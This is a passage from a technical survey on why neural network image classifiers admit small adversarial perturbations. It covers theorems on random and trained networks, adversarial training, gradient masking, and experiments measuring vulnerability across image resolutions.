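However, roughness alone does not make the gradient step fail. Take a network of infinite width in which every layer uses the activation (t³ − 3t)/√6, whose two-layer network gave the random cubic. The activation is odd, so the network is balanced. With ℓ hidden layers, the covariance on the sphere is q^p with p = 3^ℓ, where q is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The gradient has length √p, which grows exponentially with depth, so the function is very rough. But the first-order distance shrinks by the same factor. Conditioning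 on the score and gradient at x, as for ReLU, shows that a step of length t/√p lowers the score by t, with an error of order t²/d that hardly depends on the depth. In this example, a gradient step therefore works at every depth, and the adversarial examples get closer as the depth grows.

### Convolutional networks

Daniely's rotation proof for convolutional networks gave no way to find the adversarial examples, and its distance bound was too large. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step of constant length is enough to find an adversarial example with probability at least 0.95.

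They assume that every input value lies between −1 and 1. If most values are well away from zero, the input has length of order √d, and the relative perturbation is of order 1/√d. An image that is mostly zeros has a smaller length, so the same step is relatively larger. If an image is cut into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, it has 784 positions with 192 numbers at each. When all the patches are alike, the scale of Daniely's bound is ‖x‖/√192, which is 28 times larger than ‖x‖/√d.

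The proof again shows that the score is moderate and that the gradient is large enough and changes little over the step. The new part is a bound on how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input.

For a fully connected layer, a net over all directions gives this bound easily, because the entries of the matrix are independent random numbers. A convolutional layer on 50,176 positions with a 3 × 3 filter is also a huge matrix, but it reuses the same nine small weight matrices at every position. A net over all inputs would need a number of points exponential in the number of positions times the number of channels, and nine small matrices do not contain enough randomness for a union bound over that many points.

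Daniely and Mehalel avoid this with a Fourier decomposition. They join opposite edges of the image, so that shifting it moves pixels off one side and onto the other. A convolution treats all positions alike, so a wave of one frequency goes in and a wave of the same frequency comes out. Let the filter have m positions with offsets g₁, …, g_m and weight matrices W₁, …, W_m. If the input at position g is e^(iω·g)v, where v is a list of channel values, the output is e^(iω·g)M_ωv, with

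M_ω = (e^(iω·g₁)W₁ + … + e^(iω·g_m)W_m)/√m.

This matrix has only one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Each exponential has absolute value 1, so M_ω is an ordinary random matrix whose entries have variance 1/c, where c is the number of input channels. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, therefore stay bounded. The singular values of the whole layer are those of all the matrices M_ω together.

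There are as many frequencies as positions. A net for one frequency needs a number of points exponential only in c, and the chance of failure at that frequency is at most 0.01 divided by the number of positions, so the total chance of failure over all frequencies is at most 1%. The theorem needs the number of channels to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions because, with fewer channels, one of the many frequencies could have an unusually large singular value.

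That condition also applies to the input, which rules out the most familiar case, a colour photograph. With 50,176 pixels, it has only three channels, while the logarithm of 50,176 is 10.8. For a three-layer network on that many positions, the constants in the proof require more than 3,000 channels in every layer. The number of channels also can't exceed the number of positions. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels satisfy this limit, but the common choice of 16 × 16 pixels gives 768 channels at only 196 positions. The number of channels can at most double from one layer to the next.

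The theorem also excludes ReLU, because it requires an activation ψ with a bounded second derivative. With this bound, moving the input a constant distance changes the vector of slopes ψ′ across a layer's neurons by at most a constant length. The output's sensitivity to any single neuron in a layer of N neurons is of order 1/√N, up to logarithms. Multiplying the largest sensitivity by the change in the slope vector gives a bound on the change in the gradient, and this bound tends to zero as N grows.

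When a ReLU neuron switches on or off, its slope changes by 1, and the number of neurons that switch grows with the layer's width. A perturbation in a typical direction switches about a fraction 1/√d of the neurons, so the vector of slopes changes by a length of order √N/d^(1/4). Multiplying by 1/√N leaves a quantity of order 1/d^(1/4), which tends to zero as d grows. This supports Daniely and Mehalel's conjecture that their theorem holds for ReLU, but a proof would have to cover every direction the step might take. The theorem already covers smooth versions of ReLU, including those that are exactly zero for all negative inputs.

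### Why the distance cannot be much smaller

As Daniely and Mehalel point out, the random linear classifier shows that a distance of order ‖x‖/√d is essentially the smallest possible. Its boundary has only an 8% chance of lying within ‖x‖/(10√d) of x, so no theorem that also covers linear classifiers can guarantee a perturbation of smaller order.

ReLU networks don't have a closer boundary, though other nonlinear networks can, as the deep cubic network does. De Palma and colleagues' lower bound already showed this for ReLU networks in the infinite-width limit, up to logarithms of the dimension. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper result for finite networks without biases by bounding the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

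In their scaling, the score at x is about ‖x‖ times a standard normal number Z. If the hidden layers are wide enough, at least of order dL⁶·log(eL) for L hidden layers, the steepest slope is of order √(d·log(eL)) with high probability. Changing the sign means changing the score by |f(x)|, so the nearest adversarial example is at least of order

|f(x)|/√(d·log(eL)) ≈ |Z|·‖x‖/√(d·log(eL))

away. For constant depth, this matches the length of a gradient step up to a constant. Going from one hidden layer to ten weakens the bound by a factor of only about 1.8.

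At a typical input, the gradient already has length about √d in this scaling, so the largest gradient anywhere in the space is longer by a factor of at most a constant times √log(eL). An attacker who starts from a typical input therefore cannot gain much by looking for a more sensitive point nearby.

With biases, the known bounds are looser. The steepest slope is still at least of order √(d·log(eL)), but the upper bound that Dirksen and colleagues prove grows like √L, plus a term in the logarithm of the width.

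The table sets out what each theorem on random networks assumes and proves. Distances leave out constants, which may depend on the depth.

| Result | Architecture | Width | Depth | Activation | Distance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, 2020 | Fully connected | Each layer much narrower than the last | Constant | ReLU | ‖x‖/√d, times √log d | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2021 | Fully connected | Less than exponential in d | One hidden layer | Smooth or ReLU | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
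| Bartlett and colleagues, 2021 | Fully connected | Narrowest above a power of the log of the widest | Constant | ReLU | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu, 2022 | Fully connected | Any, tending to infinity | Constant | Locally Lipschitz, polynomial growth | ‖x‖/√d, times any factor that tends to infinity | One gradient step |
| Daniely, 2025 | Convolutional | Any | Any for odd activations, constant for ReLU | Odd or ReLU | At most ‖x‖/√c for c numbers per position, with an extra log factor for ReLU | None, existence only |
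| Daniely and Mehalel, 2026 | Convolutional | Channels at most double per layer, and exceed a multiple of the log of the number of positions | Constant | Smooth, not ReLU | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |

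## What training on data changes in the argument

The theorems on random networks require a moderate score, a sizeable gradient and local linearity at an input x. Daniely and Mehalel prove each in a separate lemma, using weights drawn independently of x. After training, the weights are no longer independent of x. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* proves that one gradient step is still enough to flip the sign after lazy training, which hardly moves the weights, even for networks that theory guarantees to generalise well. Once the weights move far from their starting values, the proofs need other ideas. The proofs below concern networks with one hidden layer.

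### A larger score gives no protection

Let s be the score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)) keeps falling as s grows, so training keeps raising s on examples that the network already classifies correctly. But multiplying all the weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network by α multiplies both the score and the gradient by α² without moving the decision boundary. A larger s therefore makes an example harder to flip only if the ratio of score to gradient, which is the first-order distance, also grows.

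Scores also stay moderate in practice, because the logistic loss flattens as the score s grows. Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^s), which is 0.7% at s = 5 and 0.005% at s = 10. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, estimate that training effectively stops once the smallest s in the training set reaches about log²d.

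Many networks fit the same training set, and a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky narrows down which of them training produces. The theorem covers gradient flow on the weights, not the input. Once the loss is low enough that every example has the correct sign, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the sum of all squared weights and biases subject to s ≥ 1 on every training example. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. For a linear classifier without a constant term, minimising the weights under this constraint also maximises the boundary's distance from the nearest training example, but for a ReLU network the two goals can conflict.

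### Training examples at right angles

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d training inputs x₁, …, x_d, all of length √d and perpendicular to one another, half of them positive. They compare two networks with one neuron per example. In the first, neuron i outputs max(0, 2xᵢ·x/d − 1), and in the second it outputs max(0, xᵢ·x/d). A third network needs only one neuron per class:

f(x) = max(0, u₊·x) − max(0, u₋·x),

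where u₊ is the sum of the positive inputs divided by d, and u₋ the sum of the negative ones divided by d. All three give every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1.

To compare their weights fairly, we can rescale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions, which leaves the function unchanged, until the sum of squares is as small as possible. For d = 784 this gives:

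| Network | Sum of squared weights and biases | Distance to the other sign | Relative to ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with bias | 1,572 | at least 14 | at least 50% |
| One neuron per example, no bias | 56 | 1.4 | 5.1% |
| One neuron per class | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.6% |

The network with the smallest weights is the least robust. In the more robust network, a training input activates only its own neuron, and the bias keeps the others √d/2 away from switching on. In the network with the smallest weights, all d/2 neurons of the opposite class are exactly at their thresholds. A small perturbation towards all the training inputs of that class at once switches them all on, and their responses add up.

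The first network is exactly linear around each training input, so its robustness comes from its small gradient there, of length 2/√d, rather than from curvature. The third network shows why the perturbation in a theorem on trained networks may not be a gradient step. If we count the negative neuron as off, the gradient at a positive input is u₊. A step against u₊ can lower the score to zero but never below, because u₊ and u₋ are perpendicular. The shortest perturbation that flips the sign is in the direction u₋ − u₊.

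Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point is fragile in this way if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. Let there be n inputs of length √d, with every inner product between two of them at most p in absolute value, and let each class have at least a share ρ of the examples. If n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), there is a vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n), of length at most order √(d/(ρ²n)),

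where yᵢ is the label and η is positive. Subtracting z from any positive training input, or adding it to any negative one, flips the sign. The width doesn't matter. Yet a sufficiently wide robust network exists for the same data, and flipping its sign takes a change of order √d.

At a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs. In neurons that raise the score, positive inputs have a plus sign and negative inputs have a minus sign. In neurons that lower the score, the signs are reversed. Subtracting z therefore lowers the weighted sum of every score-raising neuron and increases that of every score-lowering one. Because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, the cross terms don't cancel this effect. Some score-lowering neurons may be inactive at first, but the KKT conditions limit how far below their thresholds they can be. The first part of the shift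 brings them to their thresholds, and the rest takes the score from 1 to −1 or lower.

This z depends only on the training data, so the same vector works against every two-layer network that gradient flow might converge to. This explains why universal perturbations carry over between networks trained on the same data, which the random model could not explain.

The condition on n is strict. For d = 150,528, it allows about 50,000 exactly perpendicular inputs but only about 40 random ones. Vardi and colleagues relax it somewhat by applying it only to the examples with the smallest s. They also trained networks on random inputs in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 examples. One vector much shorter than √d flipped every example whose s was within 10% of the smallest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. The vector's length was almost the same for networks 100 to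 8,000 neurons wide.

### Accurate and fragile on clustered data

The labels in those experiments were assigned by coin toss, so the networks had no pattern to learn. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can generalise well and still be fragile. The inputs come from K clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each coordinate has normal noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1.

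With at least K·ln²d, but not exponentially many, training examples, every KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But one vector of length at most order √(d/(ρ²K)), where ρ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters, flips the classification of almost all of these inputs. A network with one biased neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

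A linear classifier shows where the bound comes from. Let its weight vector be the sum of the K cluster centres, each multiplied by its label of ±1, divided by d. The score at a centre is then about ±1 and the gradient has length about √(K/d), so the distance to the boundary is about √(d/K). Relative to the input's length, that is about 1/√K, or 10% for a hundred clusters in any dimension. The relative perturbation therefore depends on K, rather than on d as it did for random networks, and vanishes only if K grows. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network, though nonlinear, is still sensitive to all K centres at once.

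A classifier trained on data need not be vulnerable to vanishing relative perturbations. If the noise has total length about 1, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate and withstands perturbations of order √d.

The theorem's explicit assumptions, like those of other theorems here, are far from practice. At d = 150,528 and σ = 1, they don't allow even two clusters. With noise of total length 1 and exactly perpendicular centres, they allow 309 clusters.

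KKT points describe infinitely long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed that, for perpendicular centres, finitely many steps of gradient descent from small weights bring each neuron close to a multiple of the sum of its own class's centres. The resulting network is essentially the one with one neuron per class, and a perturbation of order √(d/K) fools it on nearly every input. Their proof requires d to be at least of order K¹⁰, but they saw the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

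### Finer labels and a different activation

Li and colleagues also proved that if the training labels identify each point's cluster instead of its class, gradient descent learns one cluster centre per neuron, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. Finer labels alone do not guarantee this, since some networks fit them perfectly and are still fragile, but gradient descent avoids those networks here. When the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were merged into two groups, a network trained on the ten original labels was more robust at the two-group task than one trained on the two group labels.

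Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed keeping the two labels and changing the activation. A neuron with weights w outputs

max(0, w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1),

which is ReLU for p = 1. A short calculation shows why p matters. Early in training from small weights, a neuron turns towards directions in which its total response to its own class is large. Let the class have q perpendicular centres of length 1, and let w have length 1. If w points at their average, its cosine with each centre is 1/√q, and the total response is q·q^(−p/2). If w points at one centre, the total is 1. For 12 centres and p = 1, averaging wins by 3.5 to 1. For p = 3 it loses by 0.29 to 1. The change comes at p = 2.

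A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that for p > 2 and tight clusters, ordinary training finds a classifier that withstands perturbations of almost 0.71 times the length of a centre. No classifier can do better, because two perpendicular centres of length 1 are √2 apart. In their experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 came close to this limit, while a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a tanh network and logistic regression all fell well short.

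The theorem assumes that the initial weights are very small and that every neuron starts out either clearly closer to one centre than to the others or clearly away from all of them. Random weights in high dimension don't meet the second condition, but the experiments that started from random weights still reached the robust classifier. The earlier results hold for ReLU networks trained on class labels, and this result limits them because gradient descent on clustered data need not produce a fragile network.

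### Directions without data

Melamed and colleagues worked out another reason that small initial weights matter. Each gradient-descent update to a neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so if all the inputs lie in a subspace, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random initial value.

A linear classifier shows the effect. Let the positive training input be (√d, 0, …, 0) and the negative one (−√d, 0, …, 0), and draw the initial weights with variance 1/d. Training changes only the first weight. Suppose it stops when s reaches 5, or 99.3% confidence. The first weight is then 5/√d, while the other d − 1 weights still have a combined length of about 1.

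| d | First weight | Length of the other weights | Distance to the boundary | Relative to ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| 150,528 | 0.013 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 1.3% |

Without the weights that training left unchanged, the boundary would be at distance √d in every row, a relative perturbation of 100%. The classifier gets both training inputs right with high confidence, but nearly all of its gradient comes from the random initialization.

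Smaller initial weights remove most of the problem. If they have standard deviation 1/d instead of 1/√d, the distance at d = 10,000 rises to 98% of the input's length. An ℓ2 penalty has the same effect more gradually. With learning rate η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the untouched weights by 1 − ηλ. If that factor is 0.999, they shrink to 0.7% of their initial size in 5,000 steps, and the distance rises to 99% of the input's length, provided s is still 5.

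For a two-layer ReLU network, let ℓ be the number of dimensions perpendicular to the data and a the share of neurons active at x. Melamed and colleagues proved that the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has length √(aℓ/d), to within a factor of √2. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 principal directions account for 95% of the variance. If we treat the other 631 as empty and half the neurons as active, the length is 0.63. The whole gradient of a random ReLU network has length 0.71, so the second condition can hold almost as well after training.

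Local linearity is harder to prove. Melamed and colleagues construct an adversarial perturbation that has the same direction for every input, up to sign. They start with the vector that works for random ReLU networks, which is the sum of the weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight, and keep only the part perpendicular to the data. They avoid the gradient because a step along it might switch on inactive neurons that counteract it. Even so, their proof requires ℓ to exceed 32(k − 1)·log(k²d) for k neurons, which allows three neurons at d = 784 and about 200 at d = 150,528. They regard this as a limit of the proof, which seems right because training on the subspace never involves the perpendicular parts of the weights, so those parts remain independent of everything the network has learned. The redrawing argument for random networks may therefore extend to much wider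 trained ones.

Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary farther away for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace, but hardly at all for attacks within it. Feature averaging takes place inside that subspace, so small initial weights cannot fix it.

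Real images lie only roughly in a linear subspace. Their small variation outside it also trains the weights in those directions to some extent, and it can tilt the boundary, as Tanay and Griffin found for linear classifiers. The case of curved data sets is still open.

The trained part grows without bound, so the untouched weights become irrelevant in the infinite-time limit, but this growth is logarithmic. In the linear example with d = 10,000 and a learning rate of 1/d, s reaches 5 after about 150 steps. For the first weight to match the length of the others, s must reach 100, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps.

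Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved a similar rate for a nonlinear network with two ReLU neurons and two training inputs, −1 and 1 on a line. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward the midpoint, the most robust position, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. If the error is exactly 1/ln t, it falls to 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and to 0.05 after about 485 million. The example doesn't show how dimension affects the rate, but it shows that a network can converge to a robust solution too slowly to get near it in practice.

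### Training against attacks

Adversarial training replaces each training input with an attacked version. In the linear example, this changes the weights that training on the original inputs leaves untouched, because the attacked input x − r·w/‖w‖ lies outside the data's subspace. Each step multiplies those weights by 1 − ηqr/‖w‖, where q is the size of the loss's slope at the attacked input. The attack therefore acts like an ℓ2 penalty that fades once the loss on the attacked inputs is small.

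For nonlinear networks, the choice of attack matters. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks, which made them fairly resistant to such attacks. In 2018, Madry and colleagues found that attacks with several gradient steps still fooled these networks, and that training on multi-step attacks worked better. Bubeck and colleagues, who recount this history, consider the theory behind it unfinished.

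By the gradient-step inequality, the lowest score within distance r of x lies between f(x) − r(g + Δ) and f(x) − r(g − Δ), where g is again the gradient's length at x and Δ is the most the gradient changes within that distance. Training on one-step attacks can succeed by lowering g, which protects against every attack if Δ stays small. It can also succeed by raising Δ, so that the gradient at x no longer points towards the boundary. Researchers call this failure gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

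Suppose the score falls as 1 − t when the input moves a distance t in some direction. Two changes to the function would each defeat a single step of length 1:

- A smaller gradient: 1 − t/10. The boundary moves from distance 1 to distance 10.
- A rippled function: 1 − t + 0.02·sin(100t). The slope at t = 0 is now +1, so a gradient step moves the input the wrong way and raises the score.

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.02, so the boundary is still about 1 away. An attacker can recover the right direction by averaging the gradient over nearby points or by using the gradient of the original function.

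If the function is nearly linear around x, the lowest score within distance r is about f(x) − rg, so the score stays positive only if g is smaller than f(x)/r. Training for local linearity can therefore make a network more robust, even though local linearity is also what makes a gradient step work. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the inputs, and that penalising the curvature directly gives comparable robustness. The same year, Qin and co-workers penalised the gap between the loss and its linear approximation, which discourages gradient masking and allows training with fewer attack steps. In networks that are robust for this reason, local linearity survives training and may even improve, but the gradient is no longer large enough for a small perturbation to flip the sign.

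Attacks transferred from another network can help show whether a network is robust or only hides its gradient. If it only hides its gradient, adversarial examples made on a different network may fool it more often than examples made on the network itself. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) applies this test to a method that never computes a gradient with respect to the input during training. Transferred examples were considerably less effective than direct ones, so masking probably doesn't explain the robustness. The method estimates the network's most sensitive input directions without searching for them. Seven directions out of 784 accounted for about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions made almost no difference.

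## Measurements on trained image classifiers

For random networks, the relative perturbation that flips the sign shrinks like 1/√d. Testing this on trained networks requires the same images at several sizes, which Daniely and Schacham's MNIST experiment did not have. Researchers have obtained them by enlarging small images, which adds pixels but no information, and by shrinking large ones, which removes detail and so changes the task along with d.

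### Enlarged photographs in 2018

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, started from a prediction about untrained ReLU networks with the standard initial weights, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. The derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all active paths from that pixel to the output. ReLU switches off about half the neurons, which cancels the factor 2, so the average squared contribution of a path is the product of 1/(number of inputs) over its neurons.

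That product is also the probability of following exactly that path if we walk backwards from the output, choosing one input of each neuron at random. The walk always ends at some pixel, so the squared derivatives add up to 1 on average, whatever the architecture. The gradient's Euclidean length therefore does not depend on d. If all pixels are connected in the same way, each derivative has size about 1/√d, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows like √d.

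Changing every pixel value by ε can then move the output by about ε√d, as it can for a random linear classifier. A fixed ε is also a fixed relative perturbation, so this extends the 1/√d law to convolutional networks.

To test whether the prediction holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each size and each strength of adversarial training, all with the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d. Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range also succeeded more often on the larger images, although accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on size.

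Copying pixels does not make the task itself more fragile, just as with the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. Stronger adversarial training again weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence disappeared.

On the training images, however, the gradients shrank during training and became independent of image size, even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to their initial gradients away from the training points. But they measured the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as a network fits an image even if the decision boundary does not move.

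Another experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrunk from 256 pixels a side, so that the larger images contained real detail instead of copied pixels. Ordinary networks were again more vulnerable at larger sizes. With adversarial training, however, networks achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

### The same photographs at four sizes

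Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a much larger version of the shrinking experiment in June 2026, with three datasets at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

The experiments used four architectures. Three were convolutional networks, MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The fourth was the unchanged image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, followed by a small trained classifier. Each architecture had four settings: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising of the input, and adversarial training. With three datasets and four sizes, this makes 192 trained networks.

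Their attack takes small gradient steps until the label changes. For each network, they report the mean square error per pixel value that is enough to flip 90% of the correctly classified images. Its square root is the root-mean-square change. Multiplying this change by √d gives the perturbation's Euclidean length, and dividing the change by the image's root-mean-square pixel value gives the relative perturbation. The table uses 0.5 for the image's root-mean-square pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

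| Dataset and network | Mean square error, 64 → 400 | Length, 64 → 400 | Relative perturbation, 64 → 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP, no defence | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.26% → 0.083% |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, no defence | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 → 0.91 | 0.73% → 0.26% |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ → 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 → 5.2 | 3.6% → 1.5% |
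| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ → 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.53% → 0.046% |

For CLIP on VegSeed, the mean square error falls tenfold, so the relative perturbation falls 3.2-fold. Since √d grows 6.25-fold, the perturbation's length roughly doubles. If the length stayed constant, as in the theorems on random networks, the relative perturbation would fall 6.25-fold.

The other networks don't follow a single law either. On Food-30, the relative perturbation falls by a factor of 2.2 to 5.3 across all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. On ResynthDB, it falls by a factor of 2.5 to 5.1 for EfficientNet and CLIP, but 6.2 to 18.5 for MobileNet and ResNet-50. For most of the MobileNet and ResNet-50 classifiers, even the perturbation's Euclidean length shrinks as the image grows. Telling image generators apart probably depends on faint, fine texture that survives only in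 the larger images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise the trend using the most robust network at each image size. The mean square error then falls about 6-fold on Food-30 and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. The ResynthDB figure compares two different networks, an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels and CLIP with JPEG-compressed inputs at 400 pixels. For that MobileNet alone, the error falls about 340-fold.

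Some of these changes are too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image. For CLIP at 400 pixels, the root-mean-square change is 0.0004, which is a tenth of one grey level. If the attack spreads the change evenly over the pixels, saving the image in 8-bit format erases it.

They also tested targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. For the most robust networks on VegSeed, a targeted attack needed on average 3.8 times the mean square error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400. On ResynthDB the ratio was 3.5 at 64 pixels and 3.9 at 400. They proved that the ratio tends to 1 as d grows, but only for classes of bounded density.

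### What else changes with the size

CLIP's encoder resizes every image to 224 × 224, so the network always has 150,528 inputs. The lengths above assume that the attack changes the image before this step. If so, a 64 × 64 image gives the attacker only 12,288 numbers to control. Fawzi and colleagues' formula for random subspaces implies that this attacker needs a change √(150,528/12,288) = 3.5 times as long as one who controls all the inputs. Smooth enlargements are not a random subspace, but the estimate shows that the attacker's extra freedom at higher resolutions could account for most of the trend without any change in the encoder. If the attack instead changes the resized image, d is the same in every column and only the sharpness of the picture varies.

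Adversarial training may also have been weaker for large images. During training, the attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had a Euclidean length of 0.01, as in the usual ℓ2 version of this attack, no training perturbation was longer than 2. That is 3.6% of the length of a 64 × 64 image and 0.6% of the length of a 400 × 400 image.

The networks were usually more accurate on larger images, and the 90% threshold counts only correctly classified images, so it covers a different set at each size. The larger images also let a network rely on details that the smaller ones lack. The experiment shows that practical classifiers become easier to fool at higher resolution, but it doesn't show that d causes the whole effect.

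### Localized classes and an empty bound

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether image classes are localized, which Pal and colleagues had proved necessary for a robust classifier. They drew a box around all the images of a class, with its edges along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variation. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

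The typical edge of the box, in the sense of a geometric mean, has length e^(−λ). These are their averages over classes, with the value for each whole dataset:

| Dataset | Class average, 32 × 32 | Class average, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 32 × 32 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

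For VegSeed, the typical edge λ shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume would fall exponentially with d even if λ stayed constant, and it falls faster because λ shrinks.

This makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues for classes of bounded density useless. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λd) must have a peak density U of at least e^(λd). Writing γ for the mean square error, so that ε² = dγ, the probability that the bound guarantees is then at most

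1 − e^(d(λ − πγ))/(2π√(dγ)).

For large d, the guarantee can be positive only if γ exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed, this threshold corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.50 at 32 × 32 and 0.96 at 96 × 96, where pixel values span a range of 1. With a realistic γ of 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed probability at 96 × 96 is below −10^34,000.

The estimates of λ are biased upward. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, which for VegSeed were only 300 photographs per class. With 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, the smallest variances are underestimated. For independent normal data, this would raise λ by about 0.4 at 96 × 96 and 0.03 at 32 × 32. The bias could be larger for altered copies of the same photographs, but it would have to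 be about five times as large as for independent normal data to explain the whole rise for VegSeed.

Most of the localization has little to do with the classes, since the whole datasets are nearly as localized. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other more at higher resolution, which makes the box thin in many directions. If pixels are simply copied, the box has zero volume and λ is infinite, but the relative distances between classes don't change. So the measurements rule out one proof that adversarial examples are inevitable, but they don't show that the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier.

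### The inputs a network is confident about

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in each class's confident region, the set of all images to which a network gives that class more than 90% probability. To sample this region, they start from uniform random noise and take gradient steps that raise the class's probability, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 90%.

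They measure the dimension of up to a million such samples by the participation ratio,

(v₁ + … + v_d)²/(v₁² + … + v_d²),

where the vᵢ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is d if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no resistance to attacks, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For photographs of a single class it was about 10, and a second method based on nearest neighbours gave about 20. An ImageNet network reached more than 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's confident regions were equally large for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

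Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space and so passes close to every image. They illustrate this with an m-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point of the unit cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The difference between two random points has variance 1/6 in each coordinate. The d − m directions that the ellipsoid lacks contribute all of this variance, and the other m contribute only what lies outside the ellipsoid.

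With half-axes between 6 and 30 and d = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (At m = d the formula itself gives only 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 50.)

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, or 22% of the length of a random image. The attacks in their robustness tests change each pixel by at most 8/255, which gives a perturbation of length at most 1.7. The ellipsoid shows why a thin region is farther away than a full-dimensional one, but it does not produce perturbations as small as real adversarial ones. Dimension also does not determine the distance in general, because the region on one side of a hyperplane has all d dimensions however far away the hyperplane is.

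### Starting from noise

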